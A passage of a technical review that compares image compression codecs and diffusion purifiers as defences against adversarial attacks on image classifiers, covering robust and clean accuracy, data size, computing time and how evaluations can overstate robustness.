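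The later paper settles the question for JPEG, but learned codecs are less clear because Räber and colleagues repeated the test only with CRDR. CRDR's strongest configuration used several passes with low quality and high realism, and repetition brought modest gains against weaker attacks. But the best attack on that configuration computed gradients through fewer passes than the defence used, which again suggests gradient masking. Nobody seems to have rerun the ELIC and HiFiC tests with this kind of attack, so their rise to about 40% may have the same cause.

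### Diffusion purifiers under exact gradients

Diffusion purifiers redraw far more of the picture than these codecs. Räber and colleagues consider CRDR about as robust at a small fraction of the computing time. At 4/255, they report 35.9% for high-realism CRDR, 38.7% for DiffPure, the standard diffusion purifier, and 42.2% for a later version by Lee and Kim. The CRDR figure comes from a ten-step attack, and a 400-step attack nearly halved it. Later tests have also lowered the figures for diffusion purifiers.

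An exact attack on a diffusion purifier needs gradients through a long chain of denoising steps. Storing every intermediate calculation takes more memory than a graphics card has, so early tests used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image after each step. They then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time and passing its gradient to the previous step. The attack takes twice as long, but its memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

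Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, use the same principle and also correct errors in earlier attack code. Some of it, for example, used slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when purifying the image. These are the results for DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255:

| Test | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, approximate gradients | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
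| Du and colleagues, 50 purified copies | ResNet-50 | 77% | 22% |
| Original evaluation, approximate gradients | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| Du and colleagues, 50 purified copies | WideResNet-50-2 | 81% | 34% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of 8 copies | WideResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 29.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all 8 copies correct | WideResNet-50-2 | 74.2% | 12.1% |

The purifier produces a different image each time, so the result depends on how many copies the classifier sees and how the tester scores its predictions. Requiring the classifier to label all eight copies correctly is the right measure if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Where both groups combined the predictions for several copies, their results roughly agree, even though Du and colleagues used only 100 images and Kassis and colleagues 256.

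CRDR still matches diffusion purification at 4/255, but both are much less accurate. After 50 steps of PGD, high-realism CRDR kept 23.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50, and DiffPure kept 22% in the test by Du and colleagues. The DiffPure figure comes from 100 images, so its uncertainty is about eight points either way. DiffPure has much higher clean accuracy, 77% compared with 62%.

Diffusion may be more accurate than CRDR under attack at 8/255. In a small test of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier, Räber and colleagues estimated its accuracy at 19.9% after 100 attack steps, allowing for the images it gets wrong without an attack. They describe this as only slightly higher than CRDR, but their table lists 8.9% for high-realism CRDR at the same budget and number of steps. They may have been thinking of its 20.8% at 4/255.

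### Randomness as a rival explanation

Weak attacks overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers even more than that of realistic codecs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86% accuracy against BPDA with averaging over random draws, but 42% against exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the difference to how much each purifier changes a clean image. Unlike diffusion purifiers, JPEG and simple filters stay close to the identity function. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the standard AutoAttack also tends to overestimate diffusion purifiers' robustness, so the record of 44.23% that Nguyen and Ta reported with it may be too high.

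The remaining robustness of diffusion purifiers is weak evidence that realism would protect a codec, even though their outputs are the most realistic of all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests them against an attacker who knows the purifier's random draws in advance. Under those conditions the purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations, and the paper concludes that they mainly rely on randomness to evade the most effective attack directions. CRDR and HiFiC have no such randomness, so they would not be robust for the same reason.

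Kassis and colleagues also question whether purification reliably returns an image to the distribution of natural images. They argue that an attacker with exact gradients can steer the diffusion model into producing images the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem treats the attack as changing the model's weights. The weights actually stay fixed and the attacker changes the model's input at each step, but the practical conclusion is the same.

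They then designed an attack for purifiers that vote over several copies. Faint changes to separate pixels tend to be masked by the purifier's noise, so the attack learns a small smoothing filter for every pixel and spreads its changes over neighbouring ones. It limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest change to any pixel, so its results are not comparable with those at 4/255. On ImageNet, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.4% accuracy, even with a majority vote.

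*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0%. The paper's own purifier, which uses a diffusion model to optimise the picture, was substantially more robust, including against perturbations computed on one of the failed purifiers.

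## Robust accuracy, clean accuracy and data size compared

A defence can use more bandwidth and computing time as well as reduce accuracy. In a split network, the device sends everything the head produces, so shrinking that output saves bandwidth. A codec used only as a purifier on the server saves none, because the image has already arrived. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues therefore treat the rate term in a codec's training loss as unimportant.

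### Before, inside or after the codec

A denoiser placed before the encoder can protect both the predicted label and the data size, but it has to run on the device and it also alters clean images. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) tested resizing and coarser pixel values in front of learned codecs. Both made compression of clean photographs significantly less efficient. Part of that loss may come from the efficiency measure, which penalises differences between the decoded picture and the original. A classifier might not need the detail these steps remove.

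Changing the codec need not add work for the device. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* trained the codec on attacked images. This largely preserved the codec's efficiency as long as the training perturbations were small enough. In *MALICE*, Liu and colleagues changed the codec's architecture instead. An attacker can still compute new perturbations against the modified codec, as Liang and colleagues point out for adversarial training.

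Their own refinement uses the codec's gradients to adjust the image just before the codec sends it. In practical use, the codec protects clean images by comparing its loss on the received and refined images and keeping the one with the lower loss. They switched this safeguard off in their experiments to measure the refinement alone.

A denoiser after the decoder can protect only the label, since the extra bits from a size attack have already crossed the network. The server can run a slower denoiser than the device can. In a split network, however, the server receives only the head's output, so it has no picture to denoise. None of these positions helps if the attacker perturbs the picture after the last denoising step, as in the attacks that Evans and colleagues studied.

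A purifying codec can also work across a network, with its encoder on the device and its decoder on the server. Compression then both cleans the image and saves bandwidth, but it gives attackers a reason to make the data larger.

### Bits per pixel beside accuracy

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber and colleagues measured how many bits their codecs need for 100 random ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The accuracies in this table come from Imagenette, the set with ten easy classes. The attack is ten steps of iterative FGSM at 4/255, with gradients through the codec where there is one:

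| Codec and setting | Bits per pixel | KB per picture | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 6.5% | 99.9% | 3.5% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 4.9 | 99.6% | 28.9% | 99.8% | 11.1% |
| ELIC 0016 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 98.4% | 54.2% | 99.3% | 49.4% |
| HiFiC low | 0.15 | 0.9 | 97.6% | 37.6% | 99.5% | 25.5% |

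JPEG uses more than five times as many bits as either learned codec. File headers may account for a little of the gap, since they take up about 600 bytes in an ordinary JPEG file, or 0.1 bits per pixel for a picture this small.

All the sizes are for clean images, and an attack that enlarges the compressed data could change the comparison. ELIC would lose its size advantage over JPEG's clean files if an attack enlarged its data about 5.6 times. White-box attacks in *MALICE* enlarged the data of several learned codecs by a larger factor, although ELIC was not among them.

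### How far to lower the quality

Räber and colleagues also ran the attack at every available quality setting. For ResNet-50 the results were:

| Codec and setting | Bits per pixel | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 95 | 3.80 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| JPEG 75 | 1.65 | 99.7% | 23.5% | 13.7% |
| JPEG 50 | 1.14 | 99.7% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| JPEG 35 | 0.94 | 99.7% | 28.1% | 19.5% |
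| JPEG 25 | 0.78 | 99.6% | 28.9% | 20.5% |
| JPEG 15 | 0.59 | 99.1% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| JPEG 10 | 0.48 | 98.5% | 29.2% | 20.5% |
| JPEG 5 | 0.35 | 93.1% | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| ELIC 0450 | 0.69 | 99.8% | 25.5% | 11.1% |
| ELIC 0150 | 0.42 | 99.8% | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| ELIC 0032 | 0.19 | 99.2% | 51.2% | 24.3% |
| ELIC 0016 | 0.14 | 98.4% | 54.2% | 28.9% |
| ELIC 0008 | 0.09 | 95.6% | 53.4% | 27.5% |
| ELIC 0004 | 0.06 | 90.1% | 51.3% | 26.1% |
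| HiFiC high | 0.46 | 99.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| HiFiC medium | 0.43 | 99.5% | 31.0% | 15.8% |
| HiFiC low | 0.15 | 97.6% | 37.6% | 20.1% |

(The paper labels these budgets as Euclidean lengths, but the figures match its results for per-pixel budgets.)

Stronger compression stops helping at about quality 15 for JPEG and at setting 0016 for ELIC. HiFiC shows no such turning point, but it has only three settings, and two of them produce almost the same amount of data.

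The two turning points seem to have different causes. At 4/255, ELIC 0016 keeps 55% of its clean accuracy and ELIC 0004, the stronger setting, keeps 57%. The two resist the attack about equally well, and ELIC 0004 has lower robust accuracy because it recognises fewer clean images. JPEG keeps 31% of its clean accuracy at quality 15 and 24% at quality 5. Heavy JPEG compression seems to make the images that are still recognised easier to attack, perhaps because its block edges leave the classifier less certain.

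The best setting also depends on the classifier. With the vision transformer at 8/255, ELIC's robust accuracy rose with every increase in compression, from 3.2% at setting 0450 to 24.3% at setting 0004.

The learned codecs have a much smaller advantage at similar data sizes. JPEG 10, ELIC 0150 and HiFiC medium all use between 0.42 and 0.48 bits per pixel. Of the three, ELIC has the highest robust accuracy at 4/255, but JPEG has the highest at 8/255. ELIC's main advantage is that it can compress images several times harder before clean accuracy drops.

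### Which settings can be ruled out

Each setting produces a particular data size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. If only these measures matter, there is no reason to choose a dominated setting. The remaining settings form the trade-off curve, and the choice among them depends on what matters most in the application.

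HiFiC medium, for example, dominates HiFiC high because it produces less data and has higher accuracy with and without an attack. ELIC 0016 dominates HiFiC low with the ResNet-50 but not with the vision transformer, where HiFiC low's clean accuracy is 0.2 points higher, a difference of about eight images out of 3,925. ELIC 0016 does not dominate JPEG 25 with either classifier, because JPEG 25 has higher clean accuracy.

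With the ResNet-50 at 4/255, ELIC 0150 dominates JPEG 25 and every other JPEG setting except quality 5, which ELIC 0016 dominates. Only ELIC settings are on the trade-off curve at that budget. At 8/255, JPEG 25, JPEG 35 and HiFiC medium are also on the curve, HiFiC medium by only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Each curve therefore applies only to one attack and one budget.

These results also depend on Imagenette being easy. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues found much larger losses of clean accuracy:

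| Codec | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD at 4/255 | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 74.8% | 2.7% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 70.8% | 10.1% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

The three methods rank in reverse order on clean and robust accuracy, so none is better than another on every measure, whatever their data sizes. JPEG's lead of nine or ten points in clean accuracy with the ResNet-50 would matter a great deal in a system that rarely faces attacks. The PGD attack used only ten steps, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

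### The object-mask results need a separate comparison

Under size attacks at 8/255 and 16/255, the object-mask denoiser of Zhang and colleagues shrinks the data and raises accuracy. At 2/255 and 4/255, it still shrinks the data but lowers accuracy by one to two and a half points, so neither using it nor leaving it out is better on both measures.

Even at the larger budgets, the denoiser outperforms an undefended network on only two of the three measures, robust accuracy and data size. Without a figure for clean accuracy, we cannot tell whether it is better overall.

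A trade-off curve should vary something the defender controls, such as the weight on total variation or the number of smoothing steps. The results at the four budgets do not form such a curve, because the attacker chooses the budget and the defender cannot pick the better result at 2/255 over the worse one at 16/255.

These results also can't be plotted on the same curve as those for JPEG, ELIC and HiFiC. Räber and colleagues used attacks meant to change the label and measured the size of clean images, while Zhang and colleagues used attacks on the size and measured the size of the attacked images. Both experiments limit pixel changes to 4/255, but different attacks can do different amounts of damage within that limit. One pipeline rebuilds a picture for an ordinary classifier, while the other sends features to the second half of a network. The accuracies are also for different tasks, one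 with ten classes and the other with 1,000.

ELIC 0016 needs about 0.9 KB for a clean picture, and the split network needs 9.62 KB. These sizes aren't enough to compare the two, because the split network's head is small enough for a weak device and a size attack might affect them very differently.

### Smaller pictures

Shrinking the picture before compression is another way to save data. A 112 by 112 picture has a quarter of the pixels of a 224 by 224 one, but usually needs somewhat more bits per pixel. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how picture size affects robustness. They prepared networks for three picture sizes on each of five data sets and ran four attacks with total variation denoising, JPEG or no defence. They appear to have computed the attacks without accounting for the defences.

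On ImageNet, the undefended networks kept at most 3.1% accuracy at any image size. With either defence, accuracy was higher for larger images at small attack budgets, but fell faster as the budget grew. Images of 224 by 224 pixels had the highest accuracy at every budget with total variation denoising, but very low accuracy with JPEG at 8/255 and 16/255.

Pan and Zufelt suggest that a large picture keeps more useful detail after smoothing, but also gives the attacker more pixels to change. The extra detail matters more at small attack budgets. Very small pictures have little detail to spare. On handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels, total variation denoising did more damage than the attacks at budgets up to 8/255.

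Higher contrast usually helped as well, which makes sense because the same limit on pixel changes is then smaller relative to the picture's contrast. But it would probably increase the data size, since lowering the contrast shrank the split network's data.

The study is mainly of historical interest now, because attackers can defeat both JPEG and total variation by accounting for them. It still shows that a result for one image size may not hold for another.

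### Computing time

Räber and colleagues timed their defences on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A ResNet-50 took 5 ms per image without a codec, 8 ms with JPEG and 14 ms with ELIC or HiFiC. Five passes through the codec took 33 ms with HiFiC and 36 ms with ELIC, so each extra pass added about 5 ms.

The learned codecs seem to have run without writing a bitstream, which is reasonable for a purifier. A device that sends the compressed image would also need time for entropy coding, and its processor would probably be much slower than the graphics card.

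Diffusion is far slower than CRDR. In *Keep It Real*, CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while the diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim took over an hour. The classifier alone took half a second, so adding CRDR made the pipeline take four times as long, and adding the diffusion purifier made it take more than 7,200 times as long.

Slow defences are also hard to test, so they may look robust partly because few people have the computing power to attack them thoroughly. When Räber and colleagues attacked a shortened version of the diffusion purifier, each of their two data-centre graphics cards processed only 16 images a day.

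The computation the object-mask denoiser needs on a small device can only be estimated roughly. One smoothing step updates 150,528 values with about a dozen simple operations each, or roughly 2 million operations in total. The head has about 140,000 weights and applies them at many positions in the picture. If it used each weight at only 1,000 positions, one run would take 140 million multiplications, about as many operations as 70 smoothing steps. The extra run of the head that produces the mask may therefore take more computation than the smoothing.

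Denoising saves time only if it takes less time than sending the extra bits. In the SHIELD tests, total variation denoising took about 50 ms per image on a desktop computer. At 4/255, the object-mask denoiser removes 4.56 KB from an attacked image, or about 36,500 bits, which a connection of 1 megabit per second would send in about 36 ms. If this denoiser also took 50 ms, it would save time only on connections slower than about 0.7 megabits per second. It could still be worthwhile where many devices share a connection, or where transmission uses scarce battery power.

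Refining the image through the codec costs more per step because of the gradients, but Liang and colleagues reduced the many steps of an older version to one. They also tried simply adding random noise before compression, which takes almost no computing. Their attack tried to make the codec output a different picture, and it ignored both defences:

| Codec | No defence | Random noise | One refinement step |
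|---|---|---|---|
| DCAE | 1.31 bits per pixel | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| CCA | 4.08 bits per pixel | 3.75 | 1.97 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 11.15 bits per pixel | 9.72 | 6.24 |

Adding noise achieved most of the saving with DCAE but little with the other two codecs. It is also risky for clean images, because even mild Gaussian noise increased the size of the split network's data.

### Adding a codec to a hardened classifier

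Adversarial training happens before the classifier is used, so it adds no computing time per image. Combining it with a codec might work better than either alone if the codec removed perturbations that adversarial training could not handle. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues tested this with 11 leading ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models. They put CRDR, set to high quality and high realism, in front of each classifier and attacked the combination with white-box PGD.

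Accuracy fell for all 11 classifiers at every budget, and also without an attack:

| | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without CRDR | 78.3% | 61.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| Average accuracy with CRDR | 76.0% | 56.5% | 36.3% | 13.9% |
| Smallest loss, in points | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Largest loss, in points | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Gradient masking cannot explain these losses. If CRDR gave the attacker worse gradients, the attack would be weaker and the combination would look more robust than it is. The true losses could therefore be larger.

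Räber and colleagues offer two explanations. CRDR may discard features that hardened classifiers rely on, or the classifiers may be too closely fitted to their training images, which were either clean or perturbed by PGD. Training them further on CRDR's output could help in either case, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Without CRDR, even the least robust of the 11 hardened classifiers reached 58.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 75.9% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 behind CRDR reached 35.9% and 61.7%. The comparison is not entirely fair because the hardened classifiers are larger networks, but the gap is wide on both measures.

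A hardened classifier on the server does not limit data size. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining their denoiser with adversarial training but did not test this. The CRDR results are a reason to test the combination before relying on it, because a classifier trained on undenoised images may lose accuracy on smoothed ones.
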